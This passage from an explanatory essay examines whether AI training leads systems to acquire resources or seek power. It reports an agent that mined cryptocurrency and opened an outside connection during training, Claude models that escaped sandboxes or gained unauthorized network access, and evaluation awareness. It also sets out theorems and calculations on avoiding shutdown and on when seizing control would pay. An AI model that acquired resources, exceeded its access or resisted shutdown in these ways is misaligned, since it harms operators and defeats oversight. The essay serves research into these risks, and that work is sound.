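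The judge had instructions to reward quality, and the requests spread because they came with it, which makes them another correlated response.

Hahm and colleagues ran their most informative controls on overuse of the word "AI" rather than on resource requests. When answers with the word were only slightly better than those without it, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the word's frequency from 11% to 33%. When the two kinds of answer were equally good, the frequency did not rise, so the increase depended on the link with quality. Replacing the reward model with independent ones that penalised the word did not prevent the increase, because they still scored the better answers higher. Reinforcement learning, which changes the network itself, raised the word's frequency from 19% to nearly 100%. For resource requests, the researchers showed only that the reward model selected them from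 among finished answers.

A habit can spread this way even if acquisition isn't useful, so it could become a disposition of the third kind. But the researchers created both the habit and its link with good answers, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. The habit, asking users for more details, was also mild and may simply be part of doing the job well.

### Mining during training

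*Let It Flow* describes how ROME, an agent trained on Alibaba's cloud service, diverted some of the processors meant for training to mining cryptocurrency, although researchers had not planted the behaviour. A firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic typical of mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder. When the violations recurred in several runs, they compared the times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In another case, the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer that could have weakened the team's control.

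Nobody had asked for any of this, and the tasks did not require it. The coding tasks used tests to check the agent's work, and mined currency does not help a program pass a test. In terms of the investment task, the agent had built up capacity it could not turn into reward. Its reward therefore doesn't explain the mining unless the mining accompanied something that did score well.

*Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of tool use during reinforcement learning. "Side effects" fits the evidence better than "instrumental", which implies that mining served a further goal. The agent may have picked up the idea from text about servers, or started mining while trying commands more or less at random. The mining increased the company's costs, but if the reward did not include those costs, training would not have directly discouraged it.

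The mining was not part of the agent's task and apparently did not help with it. That leaves the third kind, but intermittent episodes with no known trigger are not enough for a stable disposition. It would help to know how often the agent mined before reinforcement learning, whether the rate rose during training, and whether the agent would still have mined if doing so lowered its score. The researchers responded by creating tasks with hidden security temptations, along with examples of safe solutions, for later training.

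### Access as a resource

Passwords and access to other computers are also resources, since they increase what a system can do. A system can gain such access by escaping from a sandbox, a closed test environment. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was less prone to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

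The change did not come from a lack of skill. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the known software flaws in one of Anthropic's tests, compared with 81.3% for another recent model, Opus 5.5. So a more capable system does not necessarily seek more access, but comparing finished models doesn't show which change in training made the difference.

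Counting escapes also can't distinguish the second kind of acquisition from the third, because a login from outside the sandbox may be the quickest way to finish a task. Testers could leave the same logins within reach during tasks where the logins wouldn't help, to see whether the system still takes them.

The lower tendency may partly reflect the model's ability to recognize a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from a separate behavioural audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The essay argues that Anthropic has said little about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

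In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It was pursuing the assigned challenge, so any access it gained is best classed as the second kind.

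Serious cases seem to be rare in Anthropic's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and no others as severe. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Because the search began with signs of internet access, it could have missed a system that hoarded files or computing time inside its sandbox.

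## Does training make AI systems cautious or risk-seeking with resources?

Standard reinforcement learning does not in itself favour either gathering resources steadily or gambling for them, because it maximizes the average reward over many episodes. Whether it produces a cautious or a risk-seeking system depends on how designers turn resources into reward, and a small change to the scoring can reverse the result.

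### Averages instead of products

The organisms that left 3 offspring in good years and 0.2 in bad ones lost to a type that always left 1.2, because population growth multiplies from year to year. If these numbers are instead the rewards an AI system earns in an episode, training favours the variable strategy, because training selects for average reward, which is 1.6 for the variable strategy and 1.2 for the steady one. Even if a server fault ruins a whole batch of attempts at once, the average over many batches stays the same.

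This makes training neutral about risk in reward, but not about risk in money or computing time. Suppose a trading agent starts with 1 credit and earns a reward only if it ends the episode with at least 4. It can place bets that double its stake 40% of the time and lose it otherwise. An agent that never bets always fails, one that bets a single credit at a time reaches 4 credits in about 12% of episodes, and one that stakes everything twice in a row succeeds in 16%. Training favours the agent that stakes everything, although it ends with 0.64 credits on average and the agent that never bets keeps 1. Once the agent has 4 credits, another bet can only lower its score. A hungry bird faces the same incentives under the energy-budget rule.

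A cap on reward favours caution. If reward equals the number of credits up to 10, a safe plan that yields 9 credits beats a risky one that yields 20 or 4 with equal probability. The risky plan averages 12 credits but only 7 points, because 20 credits earn only 10 points. In the investment task, a cap removed the reason to accumulate, but here it also lowers the average reward of plans whose yields sometimes exceed it. Gambles that stay below the cap are unaffected, so an even chance of 8 credits or nothing still beats a sure 3.

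Caution can also evolve without a cap if an agent can go broke during an episode. Suppose that at each step an agent can either earn 1 point safely or try for 2 points at a 10% risk of running out of funds, which ends the episode with no points for that step. The gamble adds 0.8 points on average but carries a 10% chance of losing all later points, so it is the better choice only when the agent can expect fewer than 8 points from later steps. The best plan is to play safe until six steps remain and then gamble on each of them. The agent would therefore look cautious for most of a long episode. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) similarly treats running out of resources as a state that an agent cannot leave.

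### Several attempts, scored by the best

Developers often let a model attempt a problem several times and count it as solved if any attempt is correct. They call this score pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Training for pass@k can favour a mixture of strategies even though the score is an average.

Suppose approach A solves a problem with probability 0.6, approach B solves it otherwise, and the system cannot tell which is right. With one attempt, it should always choose A, and it succeeds 60% of the time. With two separate attempts, each choosing A with probability f, it fails only if both attempts take the wrong approach. Its chance of success is

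1 − [0.6(1 − f)² + 0.4f²],

which is highest at f = 0.6, where it equals 76%. Always choosing A would still succeed only 60% of the time, because the second attempt would repeat the first one's mistake.

This is the hedging that evolves in organisms under shared shocks. If A is wrong, every attempt that uses A fails. If the right approach instead varied independently between attempts, always choosing A would succeed 84% of the time and the mixture only 77%. The best mixture equals the odds, as in probability matching, only with two attempts. With eight, the best value of f is about 0.51. A system that could remember its first attempt would not need to randomize, since it could try A and then B.

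*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) analyses a similar choice. The best policy always picks the same option when it has one try, but mixes options when it has two or more. It mixes them more as the rewards become more uncertain. If the rewards are certain, it picks a single option however many tries it has.

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), Chen, Raventós and colleagues proved a general upper limit on the probability that the best policy gives its most likely answer. The limit falls as the number of attempts rises, and it is 0.6 in the two-approach example. They also trained a language model to imitate correct answers to mathematics problems, in four passes through the same problems. Between the first pass and the fourth, its accuracy with one attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but its chance of solving a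 problem within about 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5% to 63.0%, because it had become too confident in single answers, many of them wrong.

That experiment used imitation rather than reward. In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) applied reinforcement learning to two models, training some copies to succeed in one attempt and others to succeed at least once in eight. Their method gives a wrong answer some credit if other attempts at the same problem are likely to succeed, which keeps the answers varied. The table shows the percentage of mathematics problems that each copy solved.

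| Model | Attempts scored in training | Solved in one attempt | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 1 | 22.2 | 37.1 |
| Gemma2-9B | 8 | 20.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 1 | 51.2 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8 | 48.6 | 59.0 |

Each copy did best on the score it was trained for, as we would expect from hedging. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) adds that a model's choices stay varied under this kind of training but become much less varied when training scores one attempt at a time.

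Hedging may not explain the whole trade-off. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the slope of its pass@k score with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With eight attempts, the slope is about 3.8 for a problem it solves 10% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time, so training concentrates on the hard problems. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) argues that improving on hard problems can make a model worse at others because they all share the same parameters, which would also lower its score with one attempt.

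These experiments concern answers to problems, not resources, but the same scoring would affect gambles for money. Suppose a safe plan always earns 10 credits, while a risky one earns 30 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The safe plan has the higher average, 10 against 6. If only the best of eight separate attempts counts, the risky plan scores about 25 on average. A system trained this way and then deployed to make a single attempt would tend to earn less than a safe one. By contrast, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training objective that concentrates on the worst outcomes, which should make a model's responses more conservative.

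### Guessing when errors cost nothing

A single attempt can also reward gambling if the score treats a wrong answer no worse than no answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 60 if it admits ignorance and 68 on average if it guesses. If each wrong answer costs a point, guessing lowers its average score to 36. In general, if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs c, answering beats abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds

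c/(1 + c).

The threshold is zero with no penalty, 50% with a penalty of 1, and 90% with a penalty of 9.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models state falsehoods confidently in large part because most evaluations reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Some errors arise in pretraining, when a model cannot distinguish false statements from true ones, and they think this scoring is why the errors persist. They recommend changing how the most influential existing tests award points instead of adding new tests for false statements.

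Later reviews accept this incentive as a cause but add others. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, so a model can learn to sound sure even without a right-or-wrong test. The one benchmark it found that gives partial credit for uncertainty still tends to rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with small errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) also discusses raters' preference for answers that agree with them, and a proof that no language model can avoid false statements on every possible input. If the proof is right, better scoring could reduce guessing but not eliminate errors.

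Researchers could test the scoring explanation directly by training two copies of one model, penalizing errors in only one, and comparing how often each guesses when unsure. For resources, a venture whose losses fall on someone else is the equivalent of an unpenalized guess. An agent that scores a point for success and nothing for failure should try any plan with some chance of working, even if each failure costs its developer $1,000.

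### How trained models choose between gambles

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In one test, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, for an average of 10. GPT-4.1 began to prefer the sure amount at about 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5. Because the sure amounts rose in steps of one token, 9.5 counts as risk-neutral.

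Most of the newer models also chose the option with the higher average outcome in realistic scenarios. Older models usually calculated the average correctly too, but they more often chose against it because of details in the story. Claude Opus 5 was the main exception among the newer models. In one scenario, an AI system could accept permission to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of getting 80 or 10. In sample replies, Opus 5 took the 14 and cited the value of oversight, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 preferred the gamble even to a sure 34. Opus 5 was also unusually cautious in scenarios about its energy supply and computing power.

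Training on average reward doesn't necessarily explain the newer models' risk neutrality. Such training is risk-neutral about reward, but the amounts printed in the questions were not the models' reward. The models may have learned to treat such questions as arithmetic exercises. Mikaelson and colleagues leave open which kind of training caused the trend.

All four leading models in that test also became more cautious when the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 valued a gamble at about 10% less than its average payoff when that payoff was $10, and 24% less when it was $10 million. GPT-5.6 went from no discount to about 8%. The payoffs were hypothetical, so the results may not predict how an agent would handle real money. However, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) provides some evidence that the attitudes are stable. It found that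 five of six models kept nearly the same order, from most to least cautious, across three tasks.

### Satisfying cheap preferences

Two recent proposals would use an AI system's attitude to resources as a safeguard in case it develops unintended goals. The first is to give the system what it wants if that is easy to provide. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, 2026) compares such wants to hunger. Hunger did not evolve to make people good, but it is compatible with being good as long as people can get food honestly. Most people would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat. Similarly, a system that seeks high scores may cheat to get them, although its developer could easily give it a high score.

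The essay also considers a hungry dog that obeys for food while the trainer is watching and controls the supply. If the dog is out of sight, or finds a spilled bag of food, hunger makes it less obedient. Mallen expects much important AI work, such as safety research, to resemble the second case, because people can't easily check it.

To find the right payment, developers would offer the system a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of getting what it most wants among the things they can cheaply provide. They would adjust the payment until the system was indifferent, then keep paying it during real work unless they caught it undermining their control. If the system wanted only things the developers could cheaply provide, and was 90% confident that the payments would continue, it should try to seize control only if its chance of success exceeded about 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%.

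The plan depends on learning what the system wants. In two trials, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having such preferences, though in one trial it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. A satisfied system might also work less hard, for example by giving up after its program fails a test for the tenth time. Further training could restore its effort but might make the system harder to satisfy.

A more serious objection is that satisfying one motive can strengthen another. If 90% of a system's motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the 90% could leave the desire for power as the main influence on its behavior. The system would still have a reason to avoid actions that developers might detect, because it could lose what it had been given. Redwood Research therefore recommends satiation mainly for systems that developers have reason to think lack ambitious motives,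 and regards it as a temporary measure.

### Training risk aversion

The second proposal does not require a preference that developers can fully satisfy. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training systems so that each additional unit of resources matters less to them. Their main example is a system that values wealth of w dollars at

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

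It would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing, because it values that gamble at about $38. Its attitude to a given gamble does not change as it gets richer. Reversing the sign in the formula would raise the gamble's value to about $62. Some developers use the same kind of formula with the sign reversed to encourage exploration, as *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) does with reward.

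Suppose the system thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.5 and bring almost unlimited wealth, while developers would honour an offer of payment with probability 0.51. Because the value of wealth can never exceed 1, rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Cooperation is worth more if

0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

so a payment x of $394 is enough. A risk-neutral system would require about 98% of everything it could gain by rebelling.

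One suggested training method applies the principle that a system's attitude to resources depends on how they are linked to reward. Developers would pay the system real money, with the payment rising ever more steeply as its reward increases. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, for example, they could pay −100 ln(1 − r) dollars for a reward of r, or about $69 for 0.5, $230 for 0.9 and $461 for 0.99. The payment's value under Thornley and MacAskill's formula then equals the reward, so a system that maximizes average reward makes the same choices as a risk-averse owner of the money. But a system that cared only about reward would also make these choices, so good performance in training would not show that it had become cautious about money.

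### From $100 to everything

Developers can train AI systems only on small gambles, but the resulting risk aversion has to hold for enormous ones. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested this by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on hypothetical choices with prizes of up to $100, then offering it choices with prizes far exceeding the world's wealth. The model chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the best methods.

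In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to instil a general character instead of teaching by example. They wrote first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent and trained four models to behave as if given those descriptions, without showing them the test's menu of numerical gambles. When the researchers changed the form of the decision, for instance by embedding it in a larger task, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time. Versions trained on the original format did so 46 to 57% of the time. On the two Gemma models, training on the original format worked at least as well as character training.

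As a side effect of the training, all four models expressed a stronger preference for immediate reward, while their stated interest in wealth barely changed. One of the Gemma models also became too cautious, turning down every favourable gamble in a set designed to measure the right degree of risk aversion.

None of these tests offered a model a real chance to seize resources. Forethought acknowledges that caution about small gambles may not carry over to such a chance, and that a system with ambitious goals might imitate caution until its release. It replies that developers need a system to have only a general preference for likely small payments over unlikely large gains, not an exact formula. Mikaelson and colleagues found that caution increased with the stakes, which is mildly encouraging, although their largest gambles averaged only $10 million.

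### Would a cautious system stockpile?

A risk-averse system might gather resources as insurance, as small birds carry more fat when food is uncertain. Suppose a system with Thornley and MacAskill's formula has $500 and a 5% chance of losing all of it. The average loss is $25, but the system would give up as much as $212 to remove the risk. It would also gain from spreading its money around, like a scatter hoarder. Splitting the money equally between two places, each with a separate 5% risk, would make its holdings worth about $411 to it, compared with $288 in one place.

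Risk aversion discourages a system from gambling for more resources but encourages low-risk ways to protect what it has, such as backups or hidden accounts. Extreme risk aversion could also encourage petty theft. Forethought gives the example of a system so cautious that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than work for a 51% chance of $394.

Thornley and MacAskill consider the possibility that paid systems would save their money and gradually gain control. They reply that the payments could be as low as 10 cents a day and that a risk-averse system would avoid the risky investments needed to multiply them. This reply addresses rapid growth well, but it is weaker against slow saving, which involves no gamble. Monitoring matters more for slow saving. If hiding money carries more than a 5% chance of detection, and detection means losing everything, the system with $500 is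 better off leaving its money where it is.

The same reasoning applies to seizing control, which could protect a system from every later loss. A risk-averse system would not try to seize control while the attempt was likely to fail. If it came to think that success was more certain than being paid, seizing control would become the cautious choice. Thornley and MacAskill do not expect payments to restrain a system in that case.

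## Do most goals favour accumulation whatever the training regime?

The risk-averse system with $500 would gain from splitting its money between two places even if training had never rewarded it for protecting money. It would only need to value money and work out how it might lose it. Some researchers expect similar reasoning from almost any capable planner, because resources help with nearly every goal. They call this instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. If they are right, training that never rewards accumulation could still produce a system that accumulates resources.

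### Chess robots and paperclips

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play if it is turned off, so it has a reason to resist being turned off. More space, time, energy and matter would help it play, so it has a reason to take them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone.

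Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued more carefully that some means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return but feel no urge to do it.

Even a modest goal can give an agent a use for more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to keep checking its count. Suppose the chance of a mistake starts at 1% and each check halves it. Each check helps less than the last, but always helps a little, so an agent that loses nothing by checking never stops. If each check is as bad for the agent as a one-in-a-million chance of failure, it stops after 13 checks.

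Bostrom also says that accumulating resources may not be worth the effort if an agent lacks the technology to gather and use them easily, or if its rivals are equally powerful.

Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the case for expecting AI systems to seek power rests on the usefulness of power for pursuing objectives, not on a comparison with humans. He is answering the common objection that people seek power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and AI systems have no such ancestors. Omohundro adds that foresight can go further than selection. Competition in nature and in markets removes only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, whereas a system that examines itself could prepare for threats that nobody has yet posed. A planner could also build a large store where small ones are useless, while the species in Kooi and Troost's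 model could not evolve one through small mutations.

### Three outcomes and six goals

The simplest formal version of the argument concerns free options. Let V(A) be the value, to some agent, of the best option in a set A. If a set B contains everything in A and something more, then

V(B) ≥ V(A),

because the agent can still choose its old favourite. The extra options can't hurt as long as they cost nothing and leave the others unchanged. They help only if the agent prefers one of them to everything it already had.

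Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, developed this into a theory of what most goals favour. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. Suppose a goal gives these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six such goals:

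| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Die |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Die |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Survive |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Survive |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Survive |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Survive |

If a goal favours death, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's produces a goal that favours survival, and so does swapping it with the apple's. Four goals therefore favour survival and two favour death. The count is the same for any three different values, because it depends only on there being two outcomes on the right and one on the left.

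Turner and colleagues prove similar results for environments with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and shuffling the rewards among the states produces other goals. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, then under certain conditions at least as many of the shuffled goals favour the first action as favour the second. They define an agent's power in a state as roughly how well it could do from there, averaged over many goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever averages 1/2, and one that can choose which of two states to stay in forever averages 2/3. With n such states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1), so adding a tenth state raises the average by less than 0.01.

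"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its main theorem for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, not on how long it takes to get there. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose it could instead settle in any of 99 other states, and each of the 100 states has a different reward. Shutdown would have the highest reward in only one in 100 of the ways to assign those rewards, so most goals favour avoiding it.

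Turner and colleagues prove that most goals favour keeping options open and avoiding dead ends, but they only conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons would accumulate resources. They also describe an environment in which most goals are better served by not moving to a more powerful state. Power is averaged across goals, and that state is valuable enough for a few goals to raise its average.

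### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and Tadepalli show that a tendency towards survival doesn't depend on optimality. They consider procedures that turn a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision, and call a procedure "retargetable" if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If each setting that leads to death can be matched with n different settings that lead to survival, with no overlap between matches, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. A crude rule can meet this condition, such as their example of one that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A rule that always chooses death does not meet it, because no setting changes the outcome.

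Better training methods may be more retargetable. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which a player collects treasure in a series of rooms, the early learning algorithm DQN could not get out of the first room, so changing the treasure's value could not make it leave. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch a sword from another room if the designers value swords more than keys. Turner and Tadepalli infer that power-seeking may appear only once training is capable enough to find the actions that power-seeking requires.

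The share of goals that favour survival also depends on how one shuffles the rewards. Suppose a player has five first moves and will die unless he climbs down a ladder. If one shuffles rewards among the moves, four out of five settings favour a fatal move. If one shuffles them among the eventual outcomes, most settings favour climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli consider shuffling among outcomes the more worrying case. But a system with trained habits may be closer to the case of shuffling among moves, since training can reward a move without giving the system any goal about where it leads.

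Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what remains of the argument after training. They assume that the agent has learned a goal and that the goal fits everything it did in training. The agent then enters a new situation from which it can't reach any state it met in training, and it can either shut down or carry on. Their proof has three steps:

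1. Suppose shutting down is best under some goal. The agent collects the value of shutdown only once, but if it carries on, it can return to some other state repeatedly. With a long enough horizon, those visits count for more than one visit, so shutdown can win only if its value is higher than the other state's.
2. Swap the two values. Carrying on is now best, because the agent can collect the higher value repeatedly.
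3. The agent met neither state in training, so the new goal fits its training behaviour just as well as the old one.

If nine such states are within reach, for every compatible goal that accepts shutdown, at least nine others avoid it. The horizon determines which states qualify. With a discount factor of b, a state that the agent reaches on its third step and never leaves counts for b²/(1 − b) visits. That is 8.1 visits if b is 0.9 but only 0.5 if b is 0.5, so the state does not qualify in the second case.

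Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no state has a negative value. If every further step reduced the agent's total reward, shutdown would stop the losses and could be the best choice. The swap also fails if training has already included shutdown, because the value of shutdown is then fixed.

| Result | Goals | Horizon | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally | Endless, in the main theorem | Optimal |
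| Turner and Tadepalli | Every shuffle of the settings counts equally | Any, if new settings can redirect the agent | Need not be optimal |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Training picks at random among the goals that fit | Long enough for repeated visits to outweigh one | Optimal for the learned goal |

All three results count possible goals, and the step from a count to a prediction is the weakest part of the argument. Most possible DNA sequences would not produce a living organism, but we can infer little from this about what evolves, because evolution doesn't draw sequences at random. Training doesn't draw goals at random either. It starts from a network that has learned from human text, and it may strongly favour some goals over others that fit equally well. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't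 encourage harmful power-seeking.

### How much an unknown goal can tell us

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis with fewer assumptions about the environment. The agent faces a finite series of choices and chance events and maximizes the expected value of the final outcome. Its goal is random, with no outcome favoured in advance and no goal ruled out except indifference between all outcomes.

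Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. If one path offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. If the path expands that range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to take it and will even accept a small risk to do so. Money, energy or computing power might expand the range this way by making an agent better at pursuing any end, although Tarsney notes that this idealizes real resources considerably. Information meets the condition more easily, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it.

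But most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict in every such case which option a random agent is more likely to choose. In a version of his example with four outcomes, one path lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a probability of 1/3. The second path lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

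Suppose an agent must choose between a path that rules out one outcome and a path that makes a different outcome more likely. An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It should rule out the bad outcome, which gives it an expected value of 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It should make the good outcome more likely, which gives it 1/2 rather than 1/3. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which path offers the more attractive kind of power.

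The difficulty largely disappears if an agent has a chance at near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Both kinds of agent could use such power to get what they want. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about a system that could dominate everyone else than about one in a world of many powerful rivals. In that world, seeking power is risky and may rule out other good things, such as a quiet life.

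Even near-absolute power isn't worth any price. Suppose it would give an agent a value of 1, its present prospects are worth v, and a failed attempt would leave it with f. It should try only if its chance of success is greater than

(v − f)/(1 − f).

If the agent's present prospects, v, are worth 0.3 and the value it would have after failure, f, is 0, it needs a chance of success above 30% to justify the attempt. If v is 0.9 and f is still 0, it needs a chance above 90%. If v is 0.3 but f is 0.2, a chance above 12.5% is enough. The agent therefore needs a higher chance of success when its present prospects are better or when failure would leave it worse off.

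### Cost, delay and retaliation

A penalty for reaching the fruit can easily reverse the Pac-Man result. Suppose the player loses 6 points by reaching either fruit. Death is then better under the two goals that give the ghost a value of 5, because a fruit worth 10 yields only 4. Survival is now best under two of the six goals instead of four.

Delay can have the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.9, a fruit worth 10 that is n steps away has a present value of 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is less than 5 once n reaches 7. The risk of retaliation can too. If going right carries more than a 50% chance of being caught and ending up with nothing, the fruit's expected value is less than 5. Turner and colleagues' main theorem avoids the problem of delay because it concerns agents that maximize average reward over an endless future, and a finite delay does not change that average.

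Cost matters more to an agent that already has plenty of options. If an agent has n options with random values between 0 and 1, the chance that a new one is worth acquiring at a cost of c is

(1 − c)ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

A penalty of 0.2 reduces this chance from 50% to 32% when there is one existing option, and from 10% to about 1% when there are nine.

A planner deciding whether to save resources faces much the same calculation as a mouse that hides seeds, but it also risks its goal changing before it uses what it has saved. The savings then go to a successor with different aims, much as a stolen hoard goes to a thief. An agent might try to prevent such changes, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require it to preserve its goals.

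### Worth having and worth pursuing

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow objects that Bostrom infers too quickly that an agent will pursue whatever would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many aims, but he does not try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources, since that would delay the delivery. Having more options can also do harm by making decisions harder or provoking resentment.

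Gallow asks which choices become more likely if an agent's desires are random. He finds tendencies to leave less to chance, to preserve one's desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later, but no general tendency to acquire resources. Tarsney also finds that random goals favour some ways of keeping options open. The two differ mainly over how often acquiring resources keeps options open.

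One reply to Gallow is that acquiring resources would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks minor is already assuming something about its desires. That is a good answer for drawbacks such as lost leisure or a guilty conscience, but it is weaker for the use of time and materials, because an agent that gets the same resources with less of either has more left for almost any goal.

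Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims: that certain things would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue them, and that many agents would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The power-seeking theorems come closest to establishing the first two claims, and they are often about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown rather than power itself.

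One model he examines does deal directly with resources. An agent moves resources between regions of a universe to maximize the total value it places on what happens there. If it is indifferent to a region, it prefers to drain that region whenever it can get more value from the resources elsewhere. This result depends heavily on the indifference, because an agent that cares about the people in a region may lose more value by draining it than it gains elsewhere.

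Thorstad also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers and often describe agents with little moral understanding or motivation. Existing systems can reproduce many human moral judgments, so he thinks anyone who expects a more capable system to ignore them needs to explain why. The theorems still hold mathematically, but these objections show that the argument for catastrophe needs evidence about which goals training produces, and counting goals can't provide that evidence.

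### Plans and habits

Richard Ngo and colleagues join the planning argument to the selection argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They claim that many goals give a system reason to seek power and, separately, that training would reinforce those goals. They support the second claim by arguing that a system with such a goal would behave well while supervisors could penalize it, so training would strengthen the goal. This argument resembles the behavioural selection model's account of schemers.

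In the investment task, the agent that planned ahead stopped investing when investing no longer helped, while the agent with a fixed habit continued. But if a planner is given a much longer task with free resources, it may gather far more than it did in training. Resetting resources after every episode therefore can't guarantee that a planner won't accumulate them after deployment.

Training also influences how much the planner can gain from accumulating resources. It may leave a system with a goal that ends when the task does, a goal that modest resources can satisfy, or an aversion to taking what belongs to others. A system that wants only to deliver one quart of milk quickly has no use for a warehouse. If training leaves it wanting to keep a town supplied with milk for ten years, it has good reason to acquire one, even if it never encountered a warehouse in training.

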